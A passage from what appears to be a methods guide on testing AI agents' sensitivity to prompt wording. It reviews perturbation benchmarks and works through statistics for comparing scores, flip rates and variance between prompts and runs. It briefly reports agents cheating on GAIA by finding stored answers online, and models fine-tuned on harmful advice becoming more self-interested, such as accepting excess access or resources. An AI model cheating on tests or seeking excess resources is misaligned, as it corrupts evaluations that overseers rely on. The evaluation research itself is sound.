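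A broken output format is harder to notice. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected real requests in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote versions of each with and without the role. They removed tasks that depended on the role and added the same checkable requirements to both versions, such as JSON output, a word count or a fixed closing phrase. The personas lowered compliance with these requirements by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. They also made the answers more expert in most models.

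These models were answering open-ended requests, so the figures don't directly apply to agents. But agents depend heavily on exact formats. If a scaffold expects a command in JSON and the model puts an in-character greeting before it, the scaffold may reject the command. The tester should therefore count rejected commands separately in each condition.

### Whether rigid scoring creates the sensitivity

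Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded instruction templates. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model judged the answers instead, Gemma-2 averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper also reports a 17-point range for these scores, but twelve values with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart.) Model rankings also became more stable, with the average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

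For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, whereas the judge read an answer the model had written. Switching to the judge therefore changed both how the model answered and how the researchers graded it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, rule-based software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

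Individual answers were less stable than the averages. When people graded the answers to a sample of questions, the 12 templates' answers were all correct or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% in GPQA, a difficult science test. Hua and colleagues used greedy decoding and report no rerun control, so it is unclear how many of the differences are due to wording and how many to noise.

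Their argument applies directly to agent benchmarks that compare a written answer with a stored one. It is much weaker for benchmarks that check the final state of the environment. In τ-bench, for example, a refund recorded in the database counts whether the agent reports it formally or in slang.

Rigid matching can still affect such benchmarks in two ways. The state check may require a detail that the task left open, such as a file name. The scaffold also has to parse every command the agent issues, so a change in style can stop the agent long before grading. If a persona causes this kind of failure, it counts as a real effect on the agent, because users of that scaffold will experience it too. But it doesn't show that the persona made the model worse at planning. To measure how much of a difference comes from the final grading, the tester can regrade the saved results from all conditions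 with a more tolerant grader. Measuring the effect of rejected commands requires new runs with a more tolerant scaffold.

### Two benchmarks of disturbed agents

AgentPerturb and AgentNoiseBench both compare agents on clean and disturbed versions of the same tasks. Many of their disturbances are more severe than a few extra words.

Xu and colleagues altered one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier in the conversation, or the descriptions of the tools. They removed information from the input, added irrelevant information or introduced incorrect information, which gives twelve kinds of perturbation. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which simulates professional work such as investment banking, and 25 from Toolathlon, which involves many software tools. Each model ran every task once unaltered and once with each kind of perturbation.

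The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, relative losses of 21.8% and 26.4%. Altered procedures and irrelevant additions did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change on Toolathlon. Removing necessary information can change the task, since the agent may have to ask for what is missing. Irrelevant additions are closer to a prompt perturbation in the usual sense, although one option put at least 300 words of background before the user's request.

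All ten models lost points on both benchmarks. Run noise alone should have produced about as many gains as losses, so the overall decline is convincing even without a rerun control. Results for individual models are less certain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved seven clean Toolathlon tasks, and the published figures imply that it solved about 64 of the 84 perturbed versions of those tasks and almost no perturbed versions of the other tasks. An agent that solves each of these seven tasks 76% of the time, whatever the prompt, and never solves the rest would have about a 15% chance of solving all seven in one clean run. If it did, its failures on the perturbed versions would look like damage from the perturbations. Repeating the clean tasks would have shown whether this happened.

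The same problem affects the researchers' close reading of 30 failures by this model. They found no expression of doubt in 27 of them, and interpret this as a lack of awareness that the input was wrong. But they selected these cases because the single clean run had succeeded, so some of the failures might have occurred even without a perturbation.

Some of the APEX-Agents perturbations may also combine two changes. The benchmark has no earlier conversations, so the researchers had a language model invent one for each task, alter it and place it above the instructions. They do not state whether the clean runs included the unaltered conversation. If the clean runs left it out, part of the loss could come from adding any conversation at all, an effect that a neutral control would measure.

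In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) disturb either the user's messages (for instance with contradictions or changes of topic) or the tools' replies (for instance with errors or missing data). They ran 24 models on conversation and search tasks, averaging four trials per task in each condition. Scores fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean runs, and disturbed tool replies lowered them more than disturbed user messages did. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 81% on clean τ²-bench tasks, 72% with disturbed user messages and 61% with disturbed tool replies.

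The four trials make these averages less noisy than single runs. But the researchers tuned the disturbances to hurt one strong model, o3, as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so everyday variation would probably reduce performance less.

Some of the detailed results also need checking. In the table for airline tasks, all 16 models have the same score, to the last decimal, on the clean version and with users who test the limits of the agent's knowledge. Even rerunning the clean tasks would be very unlikely to produce 16 exact matches, so this column is probably an error. On delivery tasks, o3 scored 39% on the clean version and 56% with redundant information from the user, with reported standard deviations of about 2.5 points. Either the added text helped, or something else differed between the conditions.

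### Null tests and positive controls

The design of Kaplan's study is a good template for prompt comparisons, although the study used fine-tuning instead of prompt changes and chat questions instead of agent tasks. He trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and then tested whether they had become more self-interested, for example whether they accepted more access or resources than they needed.

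In the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On self-interest, the scores typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance. This tests the whole method, including the formula for the standard error. If ten intervals had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow. A tester with many baseline runs can do the same by repeatedly splitting them in half and comparing the halves.

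Finding no difference doesn't show that the method can detect a real effect, since a broken grader that passes every run would give the same result. Kaplan therefore included a positive control, a model trained only on harmful advice. It gave the desired answer 12 points less often than the comparison model, with an interval of 8 to 17 points. He also varied the share of harmful advice from 1% to 100% to see how strong a change had to be for the test to detect it.

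To check a prompt comparison, the tester could delete an essential fact, such as an order number, from five of the 50 tasks. An agent that normally solves 86% of the tasks should then solve about four fewer. If the comparison misses this drop, finding "no difference" for a persona is only weak evidence that the persona has no effect.

Kaplan's comparison model served the same purpose as a neutral prefix. It received as much training as the others, but only on correct advice. This training alone lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 points when its reasoning was switched off. If he had compared the model trained on harmful advice with the original model, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice.

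## Reporting the change in points, ratios and worst cases

If a prompt change lowers an agent's success rate from 10% to 6%, the agent has lost four percentage points, or 40% of its successes. The second figure sounds far worse and is much less certain. Some common summaries, such as a ratio capped at 1 or the largest drop over several prompts, will show a loss on average even if the prompt changes have no effect.

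### Points, relative changes and percentages of baseline

Let A be the baseline score and B the score with the prompt change. The absolute change is B − A, in percentage points. The relative change is (B − A) / A. The score as a percentage of baseline is B / A, which is 100% plus the relative change.

| Baseline | With the change | Absolute change | Relative change | Percentage of baseline | Change in failures |
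|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | −4 points | −5% | 95% | +20% |
| 10% | 6% | −4 points | −40% | 60% | +4% |

The last column gives the opposite impression. The stronger agent used to fail 20 tasks in 100 and now fails 24, a fifth more. A company that pays someone to repair each failure would care about that increase, and describing the change as "a 5% loss" would mislead it.

Ratios are useful for comparing models of different ability, because a strong agent has more successes to lose. If a prompt change turns one success in ten into a failure, an agent that scored 80% falls to 72% and one that scored 10% falls to 9%. Both keep 90% of their baseline, but measured in points the stronger agent looks eight times as sensitive. Ratios only make the comparison fair if the loss is proportional to the baseline score. If the change instead breaks four tasks in 100 that both agents could solve,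 both lose four points, but the ratio makes the weaker agent look more fragile because it keeps only 60% of its baseline, compared with 95% for the stronger one.

Reporting losses as a share of the baseline instead of in points can reverse a ranking. In the AgentPerturb study by Xu and colleagues, disturbed inputs lowered the agents' scores by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon, but the loss as a share of the baseline was larger on Toolathlon.

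Ratios are least reliable when the baseline success rate is low and there are few tasks. On 50 tasks, a 10% baseline is five successes, so one success by luck changes the baseline by a fifth.

### The standard error of a ratio

The baseline is an estimate too, and its error affects the ratio. If R = B / A, small errors in the two scores shift the ratio by about (error in B − R × error in A) / A. The standard error is therefore

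SE(R) ≈ (1/A) √(Var(B) + R² Var(A) − 2R Cov(A, B))

As in a paired comparison of scores, the covariance from shared tasks reduces the error.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 50 tasks without a prefix, 38 with it, and 37 both times. Then R is 0.95, Var(A) is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, and Var(B) is 0.76 × 0.24 / 50 = 0.0036. The covariance is (0.74 − 0.8 × 0.76) / 50 = 0.0026, where 0.74 is the share of tasks solved both times. The standard error of R is 0.049, and the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105% of baseline. Ignoring the covariance would give a standard error of 0.10.

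A spreadsheet gives the same answer with less work. For each task, the tester subtracts R times the baseline result from the result with the prefix. The tester then divides the standard deviation of these differences by A√N. If the tester runs each task several times, each result is the share of runs that succeeded.

Suppose a weaker agent also loses three tasks and gains one, but goes from five successes to three. In points, the loss is again 4, with a 95% interval from −12 to +4. The ratio is 60%, with a standard error of 31 points and an interval from −1% to 121%. A negative score is impossible, so the approximation fails here. Calculating the interval for the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is SE(R) / R, and converting back gives 22% to 165%. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 78% loss of successes to a 65% gain, and reporting only "a 40% loss" would omit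 that uncertainty.

### A prompt-robustness score for 15 agents

Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio to measure how well agents cope with reworded instructions:

R_prompt = min(accuracy on paraphrases / baseline accuracy, 1)

The researchers instructed GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments, while keeping all the original information. They generated the paraphrases once and reused them for every agent. On τ-bench, they could also make the simulated customer keep up this style in later messages. The score pools the five paraphrases, so it measures the average effect of casual rewording, not the effect of the worst version.

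The study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, publishes the scores. On GAIA, they ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the dashboard's page for that test. For comparison, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when their tools malfunctioned, although automatic retries hid most of those faults from them. Multiplying each agent's baseline accuracy by its shortfall from 1 gives the approximate loss in points. Five of the agents show how little the two measures agree:

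| Baseline accuracy on GAIA | Prompt robustness | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|
| 68.5% | 0.77 | 16 points |
| 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 points |
| 73.3% | 0.96 | 3 points |
| 34.4% | 1.00 | none, or a gain |
| 12.9% | 0.66 | 4 points |

The agent with the lowest robustness score lost about four points. The agent that lost the most, about 16 points, has the highest overall reliability score on the GAIA page, because that score averages prompt robustness with several other measures.

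Losses were smaller on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives scores of 0.84 to 0.98 for the eight agents with the best overall robustness. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves few ways to misread a request because an agent chooses from a small set of actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading may lead to a different web search, and the error then grows.

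That is plausible, but the paraphrases could also have changed the GAIA tasks. One sample question in the paper is about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases names both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other paraphrases may have lost details, such as instructions about format. GAIA compares the agent's answer with a stored one, so losing a format instruction could turn a correct answer into a failure.

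Rewording may also have made cheating harder. In an earlier version of the tests, the researchers found many cases of agents looking up the answers on websites that host GAIA. They have since blocked the common sites, but an agent that still finds a copy might have more trouble matching a reworded question to the original.

### What capping at 1 does

If paraphrases raise an agent's accuracy, its prompt robustness score is capped at 1. Princeton University's dashboard page *Claude 3 Haiku* lists a prompt robustness of 1.000 and an accuracy of 20.5% for that Anthropic model on τ-bench. The robustness score would be the same whether the paraphrases left accuracy at 20.5% or raised it to 30%.

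The cap also biases the average. Suppose a prompt change has no effect, so the true ratio is 1, and the measured ratio varies around it with a standard error of s. Half the time the measured ratio is above 1, and the cap reduces it to 1. The other half of the time it is below 1, by 0.8s on average if the errors follow a normal distribution. The expected score is therefore

E[min(R, 1)] = 1 − s / √(2π) ≈ 1 − 0.4s

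An agent that is insensitive to wording still gets a score below 1, and a noisier test makes it look more fragile. On 50 tasks where two identical runs disagree on four, an agent with a baseline of 80% has an s of 0.05 and an expected score of 0.98, while an agent with a baseline of 10% has an s of 0.4 and an expected score of 0.84. The normal approximation is rough for the second agent, but the direction is right. Someone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that weaker agents are more sensitive to wording.

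Averaging the scores of many agents doesn't remove this bias, because the cap biases every agent's score in the same direction. More tasks or runs reduce it by making s smaller. The bias also shrinks as the real loss grows. If the true ratio is two standard errors below 1, the cap lowers the expected score by less than 0.01s.

Readers can use the dashboard's consistency scores to check how much of the reported fragility is noise. One minus the outcome-consistency score is four times the average of p̂(1 − p̂), the quantity that determines run noise. The GAIA agent with an accuracy of 79.2% has a consistency of 0.84, which implies a variance between runs of about 0.05 per task after correcting for having only five runs. If the agent attempted each paraphrase once and those attempts were about as noisy, run noise gives its ratio a standard error of about 0.013. Its ratio of 0.88 is roughly nine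 standard errors below 1, and even the ratio of 0.66, from the agent with a baseline of 12.9%, is more than four standard errors below, so run noise doesn't explain these losses.

The evidence is less clear on the 26 tasks of τ-bench, where Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* reports a robustness of 0.872 at an accuracy of 60.3%. The page's figures fit 47 successes in 78 attempts, which would mean three runs per task instead of five, with mixed results on six tasks. Run noise then gives the ratio a standard error of 0.06 to 0.07, depending on the number of paraphrased runs. The score is about two standard errors below 1, so it is weak evidence of any sensitivity to wording. Differences of a few hundredths between agents on this benchmark mean little.

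The paper's error bars extend one standard error on each side of a score, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. They help readers spot large gaps, but they contain the true value only about two thirds of the time. If two bars of equal length just touch, the scores differ by 1.4 standard errors of their difference, which is not statistically significant. The bars also can't correct the bias from the cap, which has already moved the score at their centre. The paper's description of the bars doesn't specify whether they include the error in the baseline, which can be as large as the error in the paraphrased score.

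A tester can avoid these problems by reporting the uncapped ratio with its interval. If comparison with earlier work requires a capped score, the tester should also apply the same formula to the rerun control. A paraphrase score of 0.97 is unremarkable if rerunning the original prompt also gives 0.97.

### The largest drop among several prompts

Reporting the worst result among several prompts has the same bias. If a tester tries five paraphrases and none has any effect, the lowest of the five scores will still tend to fall below the baseline. The expected gap between the baseline and the lowest score is 0.56σ for two prompts, 1.16σ for five and 1.54σ for ten, where σ is the standard deviation of a single score. Error in the baseline makes this gap more variable but does not change its average.

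For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the median σ was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. Five paraphrases that don't affect performance would therefore still produce a "largest drop" of about 1.7 points on average, or about 5.5 points on 50 comparable tasks. Testers can check how large a drop chance alone would produce in their own test by running the original prompt five more times and calculating the largest drop among those reruns.

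Some testers count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds under every paraphrase. This score also needs to be compared with reruns of a single prompt, because an agent will fail some of its five attempts even if the wording never changes.

Even when the worst prompt really does lower scores, the measured drop can overstate its effect, because the prompt that scored lowest was probably also unlucky. Kaplan had a similar problem when he chose which behaviours to study. In a preliminary test of seven dimensions of alignment, one of the clearest changes was a drop of about 18 points in self-interest. He then wrote new questions for that dimension and measured a drop of 12 points. The two results are compatible, since the preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, but Kaplan notes that we should expect some shrinkage when a dimension is chosen for its large effect.

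The same remedy works for prompts. The tester uses one set of runs to find the worst prompt, then reruns that prompt and the baseline and reports only the difference between the new runs.

### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of tasks whose outcome differs between the two prompts. It includes changes that cancel out in the average. If, out of N tasks, an agent gains g and loses l, its score changes by (g − l) / N, but its flip rate is (g + l) / N. With six gains and six losses on 50 tasks, the score stays the same and the flip rate is 24%.

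Some of those flips would have happened anyway. Kaplan reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked a single version the same questions again, its answers changed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another.

Subtracting the flip rate between the baseline and the rerun control works well as a correction if the prompt change leaves the amount of run noise unchanged, but it can miss large effects if the noise changes. Suppose an agent solves a task in half its baseline runs, and a prefix makes it succeed every time. The baseline and prefixed runs disagree half the time, and so do two baseline runs. The corrected flip rate is therefore zero, even though the prefix raised the success rate on that task from 50% to 100%.

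It is better to rerun both prompts and subtract the average of their two rerun flip rates. If p_Aᵢ and p_Bᵢ are the agent's chances of solving task i under the two prompts, the expected result is

F_AB − (F_AA + F_BB) / 2 = (1/N) Σᵢ (p_Aᵢ − p_Bᵢ)²

F_AB is the flip rate between the two prompts, and F_AA and F_BB are the flip rates between reruns of each prompt. The right-hand side is zero only if the prompt change affects no task. For the example of the unreliable task, this gives 50% − (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%, which is the square of the change from 0.5 to 1.

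If 12 of 50 tasks flip between the prompts and eight flip between reruns of each prompt, the excess is four tasks, or 8%. The prefix may have completely reversed the outcomes of four tasks, or moved the chance of success by 50 percentage points on 16 tasks. The excess could also be noise, since counts of this size typically vary by about three tasks. With several runs per prompt, the tester can average the flip rate over all pairs of runs and compute a confidence interval by resampling tasks.

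### When "no difference" is evidence of robustness

An equivalence test can establish robustness. The tester chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice, and assumes the true change is larger unless the data rule that out. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small test can easily miss a serious loss.

With a margin of 3 points, the test has two parts, each at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a loss of 3 points or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain of 3 points or more. The agent passes both if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% on each side, which matches the level of each test.

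| Difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 to +1.5 | −2.1 to +1.1 | No | Yes |
| −0.5 | 2.0 | −4.4 to +3.4 | −3.8 to +2.8 | No | No |
| −2.0 | 0.5 | −3.0 to −1.0 | −2.8 to −1.2 | Yes | Yes |

The first two results look alike in a paper that reports only the difference and "not significant", but only the first supports a claim of robustness. In the third result, the prompt almost certainly lowers the score, but by less than the tester considers important.

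The tester should set the margin before seeing the results, based on what the agent is used for. A loss of 3 points may be acceptable for a search assistant but not for an agent that issues refunds. Readers may prefer another margin, so Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the first two rows of the table, the bounds are ±2.1 and ±3.8 points.

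Establishing equivalence takes a large test. Suppose identical runs disagree on 14% of tasks and the prompt change has no effect. With 50 tasks and one run per prompt, the 90% interval extends almost 9 points on each side, so the agent can't pass with a margin of 3 points. An 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of about 1 point, which takes about 1,330 tasks with one run per prompt. Running the 50 tasks 27 times under each prompt would take about as many attempts, but would support a claim only about those 50 tasks.

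The claim also covers only the settings tested. When Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was 75% harmful, its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 1.2 points lower than the comparison model's (95% interval for the difference, −3.2 to +1.4), well within the 5 points he had treated as "no effect" when planning the study. But with its reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the comparison model.

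### A minimal reporting table

The figures below come from an invented but internally consistent example. An agent attempts each of 500 tasks four times with a persona prefix and four times without it. Four more runs without the prefix serve as the rerun control.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks, runs and wordings tried | 500 tasks, 4 runs per condition, 1 wording |
| Baseline score (standard error) | 62.0% (1.9 points) |
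| Score with the prefix (standard error) | 61.2% (1.9 points) |
| Paired difference (95% interval) | −0.8 points (−2.9 to +1.3) |
| Uncapped percentage of baseline (95% interval) | 98.7% (95.3% to 102.1%) |
| Rerun control minus baseline (95% interval) | +0.5 points (−1.2 to +2.2) |
| Flip rate between prompts, and between reruns | 17%, and 15% for each prompt |
| Equivalence bound, and margin fixed in advance | ±2.6 points, and 3 points |

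If the tester tried several wordings, the table should give the result for each one, since readers can't judge a worst case without knowing how many prompts it came from. Publishing the outcome of every run on every task takes little extra effort and lets others check these figures and calculate any the tester left out.

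## Separating variation between prompts from variation between runs

If an agent passes a task under three wordings of a prompt and fails it under two, it may be reacting to the wording, or it may have a 60% chance of success with any wording. The tester has to run each wording more than once to find out which.

### Three parts of the variance

The variance of a single pass/fail outcome splits into task noise and run noise when the prompt stays the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, derive a version with a third part for prompts. Let pᵢⱼ be the agent's chance of solving task i with prompt j, p̄ᵢ the average of these chances over all V prompts, and p̄ the average over all N tasks as well:

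p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σᵢ (p̄ᵢ − p̄)² + (1/NV) Σᵢⱼ (pᵢⱼ − p̄ᵢ)² + (1/NV) Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side measure variation between tasks, between prompts on the same task, and between runs of the same prompt on the same task.

For any one task, the prompt and run parts of the variance add up to p̄ᵢ(1 − p̄ᵢ). Suppose an agent averages 60% on a task over many wordings, so the sum is 0.24. If every wording gives it a 60% chance of success, all of the 0.24 is run noise. If 60% of the wordings guarantee success and the others guarantee failure, all of it comes from the prompts. A tester who runs each wording once will see passes on about 60% of the wordings in both cases, and so can't tell which case applies.

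One run per prompt can show that a wording changes the average score over many tasks, but not how much wording affects the outcomes of individual tasks.

### Two tasks, three prompts and four runs

In this invented example, an agent attempts two tasks four times with each of three prompts:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% |
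| Task 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25% |

On task 1, the success rates with the three prompts are 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which have a variance of 0.0625. The variance on task 2 is the same. Taken at face value, this means the agent's chance of success typically varies by 25 percentage points from one wording to another.

But each rate comes from only four runs and would vary even if the wording made no difference. If σ_P² is the true variance between prompts, σ_R² the average variance between runs, and K the number of runs per prompt, the expected variance of the observed rates is

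σ_P² + σ_R² / K

The earlier estimate of run noise (success share × failure share × 4/3 for four runs) gives 0, 0.25 and 0.33 for the cells of task 1 and the same values in another order for task 2, so their average, σ_R², is about 0.194. Dividing by four runs gives 0.049, so run noise accounts for more than three quarters of the apparent prompt variance of 0.0625. Subtracting it leaves a corrected prompt variance of about 0.014, which corresponds to a typical variation of 12 points instead of 25.

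With one run per prompt, the apparent variance between prompts would average 0.014 + 0.194 = 0.208, about 15 times the corrected figure, and the tester could not estimate the variance between runs that needs to be subtracted.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* derives the same correction for the spread of ability between models. A longer benchmark reduces the bias in that estimated spread, because each extra question makes the estimate of each model's ability more precise. It doesn't reduce the bias for task-specific reactions to wording, because only repeated runs of the same task make those estimates more precise.

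With only two tasks, even the corrected figure is very uncertain. If the prompts have no effect, the subtraction will give a negative number about half the time. The tester should keep negative values for individual tasks and round up to zero only if the average over all tasks is negative. Rounding each task separately would create a bias like that of a ratio capped at 1.

The agent succeeded in four of eight attempts with each of the three prompts, so comparing averages would have shown no difference between the prompts. The prompt variance within tasks, like the excess flip rate described earlier, includes effects that cancel out in the average. With two prompts, it is exactly half the excess flip rate.

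For a large test, software can estimate all three parts at once with a mixed model, a regression in which each task and each prompt has its own random effect. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework, NIST AI 800-3, that uses such models. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the framework, uses "benchmark accuracy" for the score on the tasks in the test and "generalized accuracy" for the score on tasks of that kind in general.

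The framework's mixed models also divide the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one with word problems about simple tables and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. The language models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. A tester with several wordings would add a random effect for the prompt to the mixed model, and would need repeated runs to separate that effect from run noise.

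### Brittlebench: many prompts with one run each

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA. Two were commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0. The other six were open-weight Llama and Qwen models. The study used four groups of perturbations:

- Word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words, extra spaces, and words split apart or run together.
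- Padding with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Added text, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o.

To check that the questions still had the same answers, the researchers had GPT-5 examine 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes. It found that five had lost essential information and passed the other 99.8%. One kind of failure came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than". Three human experts annotated a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs 94% of the time.

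A prompt change can make a question much harder to read without changing its answer. The default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, a far higher rate than most users would produce.

The table gives the change in average accuracy for five of the models, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Model | Baseline | Typos | Quotation marks | Persona | Free paraphrase |
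|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | −14.8 | +3.2 |

The abstract reports a loss of up to about 21%, which seems to be the 21.6 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost when the prompt was in quotation marks. The model gave half as many correct answers as it did at baseline.

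Some of that loss may come from broken formatting. The models had to put their answer in a special tag, from which software extracted it. When the prompts also contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its responses probably had no answer in the tag.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Changes to quotation marks and line breaks affected the ranking most, while changes to spaces around punctuation had little effect. The study did not rerun unchanged prompts as a control, so it's unclear how many of these ranking changes were swaps between nearly equal models that could have happened without any perturbation.

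Romanou and colleagues then calculated a brittleness score for each model, which is the share of the variance in single outcomes that lies within questions rather than between them. The score was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

Each model answered each version of a question only once, so the prompt part of the variation also contains any run noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound. They assume run noise is negligible when decoding is close to deterministic, but acknowledge that it may not be for models they accessed through a provider's service.

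Intraclass correlations (ICCs) from repeated runs indicate how loose such a bound can be, because a test that only reruns the same prompt has a brittleness score of 1 minus the ICC. That score would be between 23% and 70% for the GAIA agents that Mustahsan and colleagues tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 for models on a programming benchmark, which would give scores of 5% to 41%.

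However, run noise can't explain the main finding of Brittlebench. Typos and missing function words lowered the average accuracy of all eight models by at least four points, whereas noise alone would have raised some scores. The study provides strong evidence that these edits lower accuracy, but much weaker evidence that wording accounts for half the variance.

### One hundred answers to every prompt

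Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, avoided this problem by collecting 100 answers from each of 12 models to each of 10 prompts. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Software rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted them, a measure they call fluency. They then used a mixed model to divide the variance:

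| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Prompts working differently for different models | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

With only one answer per prompt, the differences between one model's answers would combine the variance in the last three rows. Repetition noise would make up about 18% of the apparent prompt variance in originality, but 69% of it in the number of ideas. Such a study could easily have been misled into concluding that wording strongly affects how many ideas a model produces.

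The large prompt share for originality doesn't mean that models are sensitive to trivial edits. Five of the ten prompts used a deliberate strategy, and some of these asked for unusual ideas or told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The four prompts with minor changes, such as new phrasing or typos, scored about as well as the baseline on originality. With only the baseline and these four prompts, the prompt share would presumably have been much smaller.

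The design is a good model for prompt studies, but it covers only one creative task. As Haase and colleagues acknowledge, the measured variation between runs also includes the effects of any changes on the providers' servers.

Sampling noise and prompt noise need to be measured in matching ways. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions about values. They repeated one prompt with ten seeds to measure sampling noise and tried 30 wordings to measure prompt noise. They added the two standard deviations and compared the sum with the differences between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 cases.

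GPT-4o gave a single sampled answer to each wording, so the variance across wordings already includes sampling noise, and adding the variance across repeated runs counts that noise twice. The open-weight models answered the 30 wordings at temperature 0 but the repeated prompt at temperature 1. For those models, subtracting the variance across runs from the variance across wordings wouldn't work either, because the repeated runs measure noise at a different temperature.

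### Planning a test from a pilot study

Once testers know how large each part of the variance is, they can work out whether to spend their budget on tasks, wordings or repeats. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, provides a framework for this. For one model at one temperature, his mixed model reduces to

Yᵢᵥᵣ = μ + αᵢ + φᵥ + (αφ)ᵢᵥ + ρᵢᵥᵣ

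Y is the outcome of run r on task i with prompt v, and μ is the overall average. αᵢ is how much easier or harder task i is than average, φᵥ is the average effect of prompt v across all tasks, (αφ)ᵢᵥ is the additional effect of prompt v on task i, and ρᵢᵥᵣ is run noise. The prompt variance within tasks, σ_P², is the sum of σ_φ² and σ_αφ². The full model also has terms for temperature, the model under test, and any models that act as judges.

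With N tasks, V prompts and K runs of each combination, the variance of the average score is

Var(average) = σ_α²/N + σ_φ²/V + σ_αφ²/(NV) + σ_ρ²/(NVK)

Adding runs reduces only the last term. Adding tasks reduces every term except σ_φ²/V, which limits the precision of any test with a single wording.

Suppose a pilot study of an agent that solves about two thirds of its tasks gives variances of 0.13 for tasks, 0.0004 for average prompt effects, 0.02 for task-specific prompt effects and 0.07 for runs. The tester can afford 600 attempts:

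| Tasks | Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 12 | 5.9 points |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 5.4 points |
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 5.3 points |
| 150 | 4 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 300 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 600 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 points |

Adding new tasks improves precision the most. If only 50 tasks exist, trying new wordings of each task helps more than repeating the same wording, because new wordings average out run noise just as well and also average out prompt effects.

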